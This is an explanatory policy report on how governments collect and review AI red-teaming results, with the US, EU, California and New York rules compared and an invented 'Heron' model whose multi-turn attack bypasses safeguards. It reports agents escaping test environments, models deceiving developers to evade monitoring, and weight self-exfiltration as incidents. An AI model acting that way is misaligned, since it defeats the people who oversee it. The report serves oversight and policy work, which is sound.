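# Government review of AI red-teaming reports: capacity and confidentiality

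## Why governments ask for red-teaming results

Red teaming is the practice of testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model by deliberately trying to make it do harm or fail, to find its weaknesses before other people do. Companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, do this before release and usually publish a short account of the results, called a system card or model card. Some officials want the full report, which covers the methods the testers used, what they tried, what happened, what the company fixed and what weaknesses remain. The United States required companies to hand over at least the results of such tests from January 2024 until it dropped the requirement in January 2025.

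### What red teamers do

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Testers may look for discriminatory answers, encouragement of self-harm, leaks of private information or made-up medical advice. Governments care most about whether a model could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, find and exploit holes in software, or evade human control.

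*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes red teaming from inside one developer, a company that trains models and runs or commissions the tests. In manual red teaming, a person writes prompts, reads the answers and tries again from another angle. In automated red teaming, an AI model writes the attacks, and sometimes a classifier, a program that sorts outputs into categories, grades the answers. OpenAI also combines the two by having people write a first batch of attacks and software generate more from it. Each tester records the prompt and answer, the kind of problem, how serious it is, and how they arrived at that rating, usually in a set format. Full reports are built from these records.

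In one of the paper's examples, testers found that the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A model that copies voices could help with fraud or impersonation, and OpenAI wanted this one to use only its preset voices. The company's engineers used the testers' data to build a safeguard, along with an automatic check that detects when the output departs from the preset voice.

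Companies keep red teams on staff, who can start early and be shown trade secrets. They also bring in outsiders for knowledge the staff lack. For example, scientists helped judge how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. Outsiders also have less of a stake in a reassuring answer. Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, run their own attacks.

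The meaning of a red-teaming result depends heavily on which version of the model the testers attacked. Pre-mitigation tests, run before the developer adds safeguards or with the safeguards switched off, show what the model can do. Tests on the finished product show whether the safeguards hold. The same model can look alarming in the first kind of test and safe in the second, so a reader who does not know which version a figure describes can easily misinterpret it.

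### Departments, testing institutes and regulators

A government can be involved in red-teaming in three ways. A department can read the reports that companies send. A testing institute can get access to a model and have its own staff attack it. A regulator can give companies orders, such as to produce documents, pay a fine or keep a product off the market. One body may do all three. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and take action against the companies.

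In the United States, these jobs have been more scattered. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a part of the Commerce Department that mostly deals with export controls and defence supply, collected the 2024 reports. The testing institute, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration renamed it in autumn 2026, sits elsewhere in the same department. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

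Officials who read a developer's red-teaming report learn what the company's own staff found, including faults the company has since repaired and that no later test would reveal, but they have to rely on the company's account. Institute staff who test a model see its behavior directly, but only under the attacks they have the time and skill to try.

### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A model counted even if its maker had added safeguards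 against such use. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy), their red-teaming results, and any steps they had taken to improve those results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body, was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, the order named four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

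The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of the economy for national defence. It also allows the government to demand information from companies so that it can study the country's industrial base. The reporting clause did not allow the Commerce Department to hold back a model whose results it disliked.

The Commerce Department sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, and the White House announced the new requirement three days later. Ben Buchanan, the president's special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). This implied control over releases, which a survey could not provide. Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation, according to Axios' *Commerce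 Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*. A department spokesperson declined to say which companies the requirement covered.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make the arrangement permanent. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), a company would notify the bureau each quarter if it planned, within six months, to train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The bureau would then send it questions, including about red-teaming results. The company would have 30 days to reply, 14 to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify anything still unclear. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that answering would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. If the estimate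 was roughly right, the paperwork would be a small burden for firms of that size.

The bureau's reasons were more modest than Buchanan's and did not include approving individual releases. Makers of military equipment would build on these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and could withstand attack. Adversaries might use the same models to develop weapons, so it also needed to know what dangerous abilities the developers had found. Officials could then decide whether to invest in the defence industry, how to counter the dangers, and whether the safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

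The rule never took effect. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) explains that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The proposal would have added a § 702.7 to the federal regulations on industrial surveys, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 702* still ended at § 702.6 in the summer of 2026. Because the Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to publish what companies submit, outsiders have little way to judge whether the 2024 reports were useful. A June 2026 order replaced the duty to report with a voluntary review.

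### When a duty to submit full reports is justified

The American experiment was too short and too secret to settle whether such a duty is a good idea. No official document lays the case out step by step, either. The arrangement that follows is new here, though officials, companies and critics have each supplied parts of it. A legal duty to submit full red-teaming reports is justified if:

1. the full report tells the department more than a public summary would;
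2. the department can understand it;
3. the department can act on it;
4. the harm that comes from holding it is smaller than the gain.

All of the conditions must hold. Even if a department fully understands a report and can act on it, the review wastes everyone's time if the system card contains the same information. A report with new and usable facts does more harm than good if it leaks to the wrong people.

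A full report can tell a government more than a summary because the developer decides what goes into its system card. Ahmad and colleagues list "select examples from red teaming that influenced decision making" among the things a company might choose to disclose, which means the other examples stay in the company's files. But a department gains little from the extra pages if they consist mainly of failed attacks or describe an early version of a model that the developer has since changed.

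Understanding red-teaming results takes more than general competence. The OpenAI researchers expect that as models get better at reasoning in specialised fields, people will need more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is. Officials who received the first reports in 2024 faced another difficulty, which Boak noted at the time. The companies had committed to categories of test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so two firms could report on the same danger after measuring different things.

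The most drastic way to act on a report is to stop a release. Officials might also press the developer for stronger safeguards, patch government computers against a kind of attack that the model has made easier, or pay for countermeasures. If they can do none of these, their department is in one respect worse off for having read the report, because it now shares responsibility for a risk it cannot reduce.

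A full report may contain a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known technique can speed up misuse. Storing reports from several developers in one place also creates an attractive target. The Congressional Research Service sees the same danger in the voluntary scheme of 2026, which could also gather sensitive model details in federal systems. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" in its Federal Register notice, which asked the public how the department should collect and store the data more than seven months after it had started collecting them.

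A duty to report red-teaming results can also discourage testing. The interim clause of the 2023 order covered red teaming "that the company has conducted", so a developer could shorten its report by testing less thoroughly. No public evidence shows that any company did so, but anyone drafting such a duty has to account for the incentive, for example by specifying which tests a company must run.

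A reporting duty might do some good even if no official reads the reports, which is a reason to think the four conditions ask too much. A company that has to write down its known weaknesses may take more care over them, and investigators can consult the file after an accident. But the extra care would probably fade once companies noticed that nobody was reading, and a file that only investigators need could stay on the company's own servers until they ask for it.

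### The alternatives

Governments could address the same dangers in other ways. They could have developers publish summaries, because matters of such consequence need explaining "in the public eye", as Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, put it in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). They could test the models themselves, so that nobody has to rely on the company's word. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Or they could keep sharing voluntary, as the United States now largely does, out of concern that requiring it would slow innovation.

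Each of these is strong where a reporting duty is weak. Publication helps when a department is understaffed, since any competent outsider can read a system card, but it cannot include findings that would help an attacker. Testing by an institute produces evidence that the developer has not filtered, but it is expensive, and without a legal duty the developer decides how much access to give. Voluntary sharing burdens companies the least, but a developer with something to hide can stay away, a gap that the Congressional Research Service points out in the 2026 scheme. Secrecy is another problem with that scheme. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House had shown the framework for its reviews only to a select group of companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy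 group, joined others in asking the president to publish it.

A government can test a model itself and also ask for the developer's red-teaming results. Testers at an institute who have read the developer's full report know which attacks the company has tried, and can spend their limited time with the model on others.

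## What a full report contains that a summary leaves out

The information missing from system cards is mostly context: who attacked the model, which version they attacked, how hard they tried, and what the company did after they succeeded. Without it, even an accurate result is hard to interpret.

### The parts of a full report

A red team writes several documents during an exercise. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* comes with samples of a working record of attack scenarios and their results, a report of the results, and a final report. A department that asks for the full report wants all of these documents.

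A reader first needs to know what harm the testers had in mind and who would cause it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a highly dangerous pathogen. A model could be useless to a state laboratory and still help such a group, so "low biological risk" means little unless the reader knows which attacker the testers considered.

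The report should also include the testers' instructions, because these affect how much the testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had one model follow them to make 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14% when they did not. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks succeeded 14% of the time when the instructions were to look for physical harm in general, but only about 5% when they named a particular kind of physical harm, because the model refused more often.

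The researchers conclude that a success rate reported without its instructions is "uninterpretable". That seems too strong for the average differences, which were only a few percentage points. The effect of the examples may also come partly from other features of the instructions that contained them. But on one model the gap was nearly threefold, which is enough to make a worrying result look reassuring.

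The exact version of the model and the safeguards that were on matter as much. Ahmad and colleagues list four stages at which OpenAI may give testers access: before any safeguards are added, with some of them, with all of them, and after release. Early versions are often harder to use, so they can make a model look less capable than it will be. Testing after release shows how the real product behaves, but by then the public can run into the same problems. If a company tested one version and released another, McCaslin and colleagues want it to estimate how much the two differ in ability.

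Testers vary widely in skill and in how much time they get. Feffer and colleagues found exercises that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, with testers ranging from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one developer reports that its outside testers worked with the safety filters off and that their longest continuous access was between three and five weeks. They could send more queries than ordinary customers, but the company still capped the number. Attackers have no deadline after a release, so a reader needs to know these limits to judge how much weight to give a clean result.

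The number of attempts and successes is easy to misread. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that an "attack success rate" can mean very different things. One published comparison gave a new attack method 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method collected 392 answers to each harmful request and picked the most promising, while the older one got a single answer. If a request works 1% of the time, it has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave an older Meta model 160 supposedly harmful requests, 50 times each, using no attack method but turning up the randomness of its answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a successful attack.

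Some of those 160 requests were not harmful. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten that the original researchers classed as forbidden political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Graders make mistakes too. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models each give in half of the time, but a grader that is right 80% of the time scores one at 46% and the other at 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. To detect these problems, a reader needs the requests, the answers and the grading rules as well as the percentages.

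A full report has a separate record for each successful attack. The software platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), for example, stores the prompt, the answer, a score from 0 to 1 for how completely the model complied, one of five severity levels from "info" to "critical", and a link to the whole conversation. Officials can read the conversation and disagree with the rating.

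Finally, the report covers what the company did about each finding, whether anyone retried the attack after a fix, and what remains unfixed. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), red teams that test ordinary computer networks already have to demonstrate a weakness and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the organisation has to work with them on the repair. AI red teaming has not yet shown the same commitment. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard templates for reporting flaws and using the findings in later rounds of testing. A company that lists no remaining weaknesses probably has not looked hard enough, since a competition cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products.

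### Safety cases and incident reports

Developers also write safety cases, which are easy to confuse with full reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is acceptably safe. The company can stop testing once the argument is good enough. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can make its case by showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, without ever checking whether the safeguards work. If its next model has the ability, the company will depend on untested safeguards. A full red-teaming report contains the evidence against the company's argument as well as the evidence for it.

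An incident report covers something that has already gone wrong, and the deadlines are short. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A weakness that testers find before release would not normally count as an incident, however serious it is.

### One finding in three versions

Suppose a developer hires two security specialists to test whether its new model, Heron, will help someone break into a company's network. (This example is invented.) The model usually refuses, but it sometimes complies when the specialists spread the request over a long conversation. The developer adds a filter that checks whole conversations, and the specialists test again. The developer could describe this work in a system card, in a short confidential summary for a regulator, or in a full report.

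| | Public summary | Regulator's summary | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Misuse for cyberattacks | Help with breaking into a company's network | The same, plus the attacker's assumed skills and the testers' instructions |
| Model version | Not given | Pre-release version, all safeguards on | Third pre-release version, all safeguards on; the company released the fifth |
| Testers and access | "External experts" | Two security specialists, ten days | Their qualifications, their ten days and their daily query limit |
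| First test | One weakness | 18 successes in 240 attempts | All 240 conversations, with the grading |
| Severity | Not given | High | High, with reasons; one specialist preferred "critical" |
| Fix | "Fixed before release" | A filter on whole conversations | How the filter works and how often it blocks harmless requests |
| Retest | Not given | No successful attack | No success in 20 attempts, all in English, on the fifth version |
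| Remaining weaknesses | Not given | Not given | The filter does not cover businesses that connect their own software to Heron |

The public summary is accurate except for the word "fixed", which overstates the result, and most readers would assume that the problem had gone away. An official with the regulator's summary knows that the attack used to work 7.5% of the time and failed whenever the specialists tried it again, but not that they tried only 20 times or that business customers can still get the old behaviour. The gap for business customers is the most useful fact in the file, and the company has a good reason not to publish it, since it would show attackers where to go.

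### How much a clean retest proves

"No successful attack" means something different after 20 attempts than after 300, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. If an attack really works a fraction *p* of the time, the chance that *n* attempts in a row all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As *p* rises, that chance falls. The highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings the chance down to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives:

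*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If every attempt fails, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 14% after 20 attempts, 5% after 60, and 1% after 300. Heron's old success rate of 7.5% is well below 14%, so the retest cannot rule out that the filter made no difference. Even with a useless filter, the specialists would have had about a one in five chance of failing 20 times in a row. They needed 39 straight failures to exclude the old rate with 95% confidence, which might have taken another day or two.

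An attacker who can try 300 times at a 1% success rate has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, so a 1% rate is not necessarily low.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and representative of what real attackers would do. Twenty rewordings of a single prompt are closer to one attempt than to twenty, so the true limit would be higher than 14%. Attempts also aren't independent when testers learn from each failure, because their later attempts are better than their earlier ones. If criminals know a trick that the testers did not, the calculation doesn't measure how often that trick works. The Singapore Consensus warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

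If the grader misses one success in five, the limit for 20 attempts rises from 14% to about 17%. An official could do these calculations in a minute, but only if the company reports the number of attempts and enough detail about them to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable.

### What companies have left out of public reports

Bowen and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published by early 2025. For its Gemini 1.5 models, Google reported dangerous-capability tests only with the safeguards on, and wrote that refusals had become more frequent without giving a rate. Anthropic reported results for Claude 3 and 3.5 only on "low-refusal" versions, a term it did not define, and not on the versions with safeguards. Meta gave one sentence to its tests of whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, reporting no "meaningful uplift", or extra help,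 for malicious users. DeepSeek published no safety tests for its V3 model. OpenAI did best, giving detailed figures for its o1 model both before and after it had added safeguards.

To show why both figures matter, the researchers tested four models on chemistry questions relevant to weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored similarly on knowledge, answering 70 to 75% of questions correctly, but o1 complied with 10 to 15% of dangerous requests and GPT-4o with half. Anyone who saw only the knowledge scores would think the two models equally risky. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration. They used only 39 dangerous requests, had no access to versions without safeguards, and estimated each model's knowledge from multiple-choice questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal.

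Models fall into four groups, depending on whether they have dangerous abilities and whether they refuse dangerous requests. A model that lacks the abilities and refuses the requests is probably safe to release, even in a form that anyone can download and modify. If it lacks the abilities but does not refuse, the company should improve its safeguards before it trains a stronger model. A model that has the abilities but refuses reliably may be safe to run on the company's own servers, as long as nobody steals it. One that has the abilities and does not refuse should stay unreleased until the safeguards improve. An official who sees only one of the two results cannot tell which group a model belongs to.

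STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is a more systematic way to look for gaps. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, how the test was built and graded, how testers got the model to perform at its best, the results, the comparison with human experts, and the interpretation. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The draft went to 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies for comment. A company that withholds a dangerous detail can still get credit if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a testing institute, that publicly vouches for it.

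Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three of the most detailed public reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then all three settled the disagreements and asked the companies for objections. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Seven of the 23 criteria in the overall tally went unmet in all three reports. None of the companies gave sample questions, full details of how they drew out the model's abilities, or a clear account of what evidence would have changed their conclusions.

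Some of the omissions changed the meaning of a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested no improvement. OpenAI had used an easier format, with a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used the harder format it recommends, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat them on three tests and came close enough to count as equal on the other three.

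All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score the reports differently. They looked at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, because STREAM does not yet cover red teaming, so red-teaming write-ups might be better or worse. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time, so the scores from spring 2025 may be too harsh on companies today. But the gap between public and confidential versions has not closed. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because it had seen examples that the company left out of its published risk report.

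### Standards for reports to regulators

Delaney and colleagues wrote their April 2026 guide for reports on the risks of models that companies use internally, often for weeks or months before release, but most of its advice applies just as well to red teaming. They recommend that reports to regulators be "as complete as reasonably possible", with redactions only in the public summaries and details of defences against the company's own staff in a separate confidential annex.

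The guide asks companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, as engineers do in the nuclear and aviation industries. The developer of Heron would have to write that 20 attempts are too few to show that the filter works. Companies have little incentive to do this well, and a weak counterargument is easy to write, so a reviewer would have to know enough to recognize one.

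Companies should also acknowledge uncertainty and, where they can, give an honest range instead of a falsely precise result. Heron, for example, would write "between 0 and 14%" instead of "no successful attack". Where a company leaves out a kind of evidence that the guide lists, it should explain why, so that readers can tell a deliberate decision from an oversight. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, it said that some sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model was not yet good enough at working independently. Explaining omissions may be the most valuable of the standards because it takes a company only a few sentences and gives officials a list of questions to follow up.

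A technical annex contains the full methods, including the prompts, the scoring criteria and the software around the model, so that auditors can check the results and other developers can repeat the tests. Delaney and colleagues also want companies to follow existing standards such as STREAM where they can, so that a department can compare companies.

### Whether longer reports hide more

A company could comply with all this and still bury an important conversation among thousands of unimportant ones. The volumes are already too large for people to read. Feffer and colleagues collected 20,812 usable answers in their experiment, decided that was too many to review by hand, and had another model grade them. A full report also doesn't guarantee good testing. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it contains enough detail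 for a reader to notice the flaws.

This is a good argument against asking for everything in no particular order. A department could instead require every company's report to open with a short section covering the same items, roughly the rows of the Heron table, with a reference from each item to its evidence. Most of STREAM's questions can be answered in a few sentences. To mislead officials about the retest, Heron's developer would then have to write a false number on the first page, which is a much bigger risk than leaving the true one on page 900. Length can also vary with the danger. Delaney and colleagues suggest a comprehensive report after a big jump in abilities and a brief update when little has changed.

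Better system cards would give governments less reason to ask for full reports. Companies could publish the number of attempts, the version tested and the scores of human experts without helping an attacker much, and outsiders could then find many of the problems that Reed and colleagues found. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies give their full methods and results to testing institutes, which would write summaries for the public. Even with excellent system cards, officials would need the full report to see the successful attacks, the techniques that a competitor might copy, and the unfixed weaknesses.

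## What developers must submit today, and to whom

As of December 2026, a company that sells a powerful AI model around the world must submit documents to officials in Brussels, California, Seoul and Beijing, and from January it must also submit them to New York. Only the Brussels filing comes close to a full red-teaming report. California and New York require summaries and incident notices, South Korea requires an account of safety measures, and China requires test results that mostly concern forbidden content. Companies share their results with Washington and London by agreement. The regimes also differ in who must report, which body receives the documents, when they are due, and the consequences of not complying.

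### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for model makers on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the 2024 American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold. It must also test the model, document its adversarial testing, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

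The Act says little about how a company should show that it has done all this. The details are in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which companies are free to sign or ignore. Signatories must give the AI Office a "Model Report" on each model of this kind that they put on the European market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the Code, the report has to contain:

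- a description of the model, the versions on offer, how the model should behave, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything);
- the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, the safety margin it left, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all test results that help to explain the risks, with the methods, the scoring, the effort that went into drawing out the model's abilities, and the scores of human experts where they exist;
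- the access and other resources that testers had, both on staff and outside the company;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- the reports of outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

This would cover most of the full report on Heron, the invented model. The developer would have to compare results across versions, so officials would learn that the specialists first attacked one version and later retested another. The gap for business customers would belong under the limitations of the safeguards.

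The AI Office would not automatically get all 240 conversations from the first test. For each test, a company has to supply at least five random samples of what went into the model and what came out. Only 18 of the Heron conversations contain a successful attack, so the chance that a random five include none of them is

(222/240) × (221/239) × (220/238) × (219/237) × (218/236) ≈ 0.67.

Officials would need 36 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Companies must also include any conversation that materially affects the understanding of a risk. That should cover some of the 18 successes, but the company decides which conversations qualify. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample. The company must also keep a detailed description of its tests for ten years and provide it on request.

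The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so officials may get no chance to read it before the public can use the model. A company can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report covers the company's reasons for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risk picture. It does not have to include the test results, so the AI Office may not see most of the evidence that the model is safe until three weeks after release.

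After that, the company must update the report whenever something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, such as an incident or a large change in the model's abilities. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or the company will replace it with a more capable one within a month. It must get each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

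Signatories may redact the AI Office's copy only where their own country's national security laws require it. An American company might use this exception to withhold tests about nuclear weapons, since some information about their design is secret by law. Companies publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

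Incident reports have separate deadlines. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, that counts as a cybersecurity breach.

#### Companies that did not sign

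Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still binds both companies. A company outside the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. It must also keep technical documentation that includes its evaluation results and, where applicable, a detailed description of its red teaming, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request.

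Officials receive a Code signatory's report without asking, while a non-signatory's evidence stays with the company until the Commission requests it. The Commission warns in its guidelines that non-signatories should expect more requests. But signing is not proof of compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

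Penalties come from the Act, not the Code. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it has had this power since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter. They also warned that hundreds of models might cross the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

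### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and adds duties for those whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

Most of what the large companies must write is for the public. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. With every new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the transparency report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

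The state government receives much less. Large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, such as writing code or running experiments. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets a different reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. Companies file through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

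Heron's red-teaming results would not normally be in that filing, because the specialists tested whether a customer could use the model to break into a network, and the quarterly summary covers dangers that arise inside the developer. The office would have to read the public system card instead. A company that redacts a public document must describe and justify the redaction and keep the removed text for five years, but the law does not let the office demand that text.

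According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The state's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Most definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

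The law requires companies to disclose dangerous deception by a model, but it leaves out deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A company has no incident to report if its red team sets out to make a model lie and succeeds, but it might if the model lies about its safeguards during a test of something else. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, described the requirement more broadly when the governor signed the law, reporting that companies would have to disclose dangerous deception during testing.

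Events in 2026 showed the limits of the definition. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like these, and how to require outside evaluators. California published its recommendations for new legislation on 18 November (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026), but they are not yet law.

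The attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation. A smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face this fine.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a rewritten version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. The rewrite brought the act close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million, the same required public documents and nearly the same definition of an incident.

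Developers file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers. Its portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

California has no equivalent to this registration requirement, under which a large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and three contacts for official questions, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's operating costs. Through registration, the state learns which companies should be reporting and whom to call when a report doesn't arrive.

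The law also requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, as in California. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* puts the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter. A company that wants another schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the state. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe it has, so a company can't wait for its investigation to end.

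A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file the registration statement or giving false information in it. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

New York may later require more. DWT's law firm analysis *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act, a broad power that the California agency lacks. Those rules could specify what a summary must contain, but probably could not turn it into a full report. A bill called RAISE Act 2.0 would go further. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the bill would charge the fines by the day and require annual outside audits and quarterly reports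 on research that AI systems carry out. Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect in 2027 and already includes independent audits.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to companies whose AI systems exceed a threshold of training computation, which a government decree sets at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The decree also adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's safety and rights.

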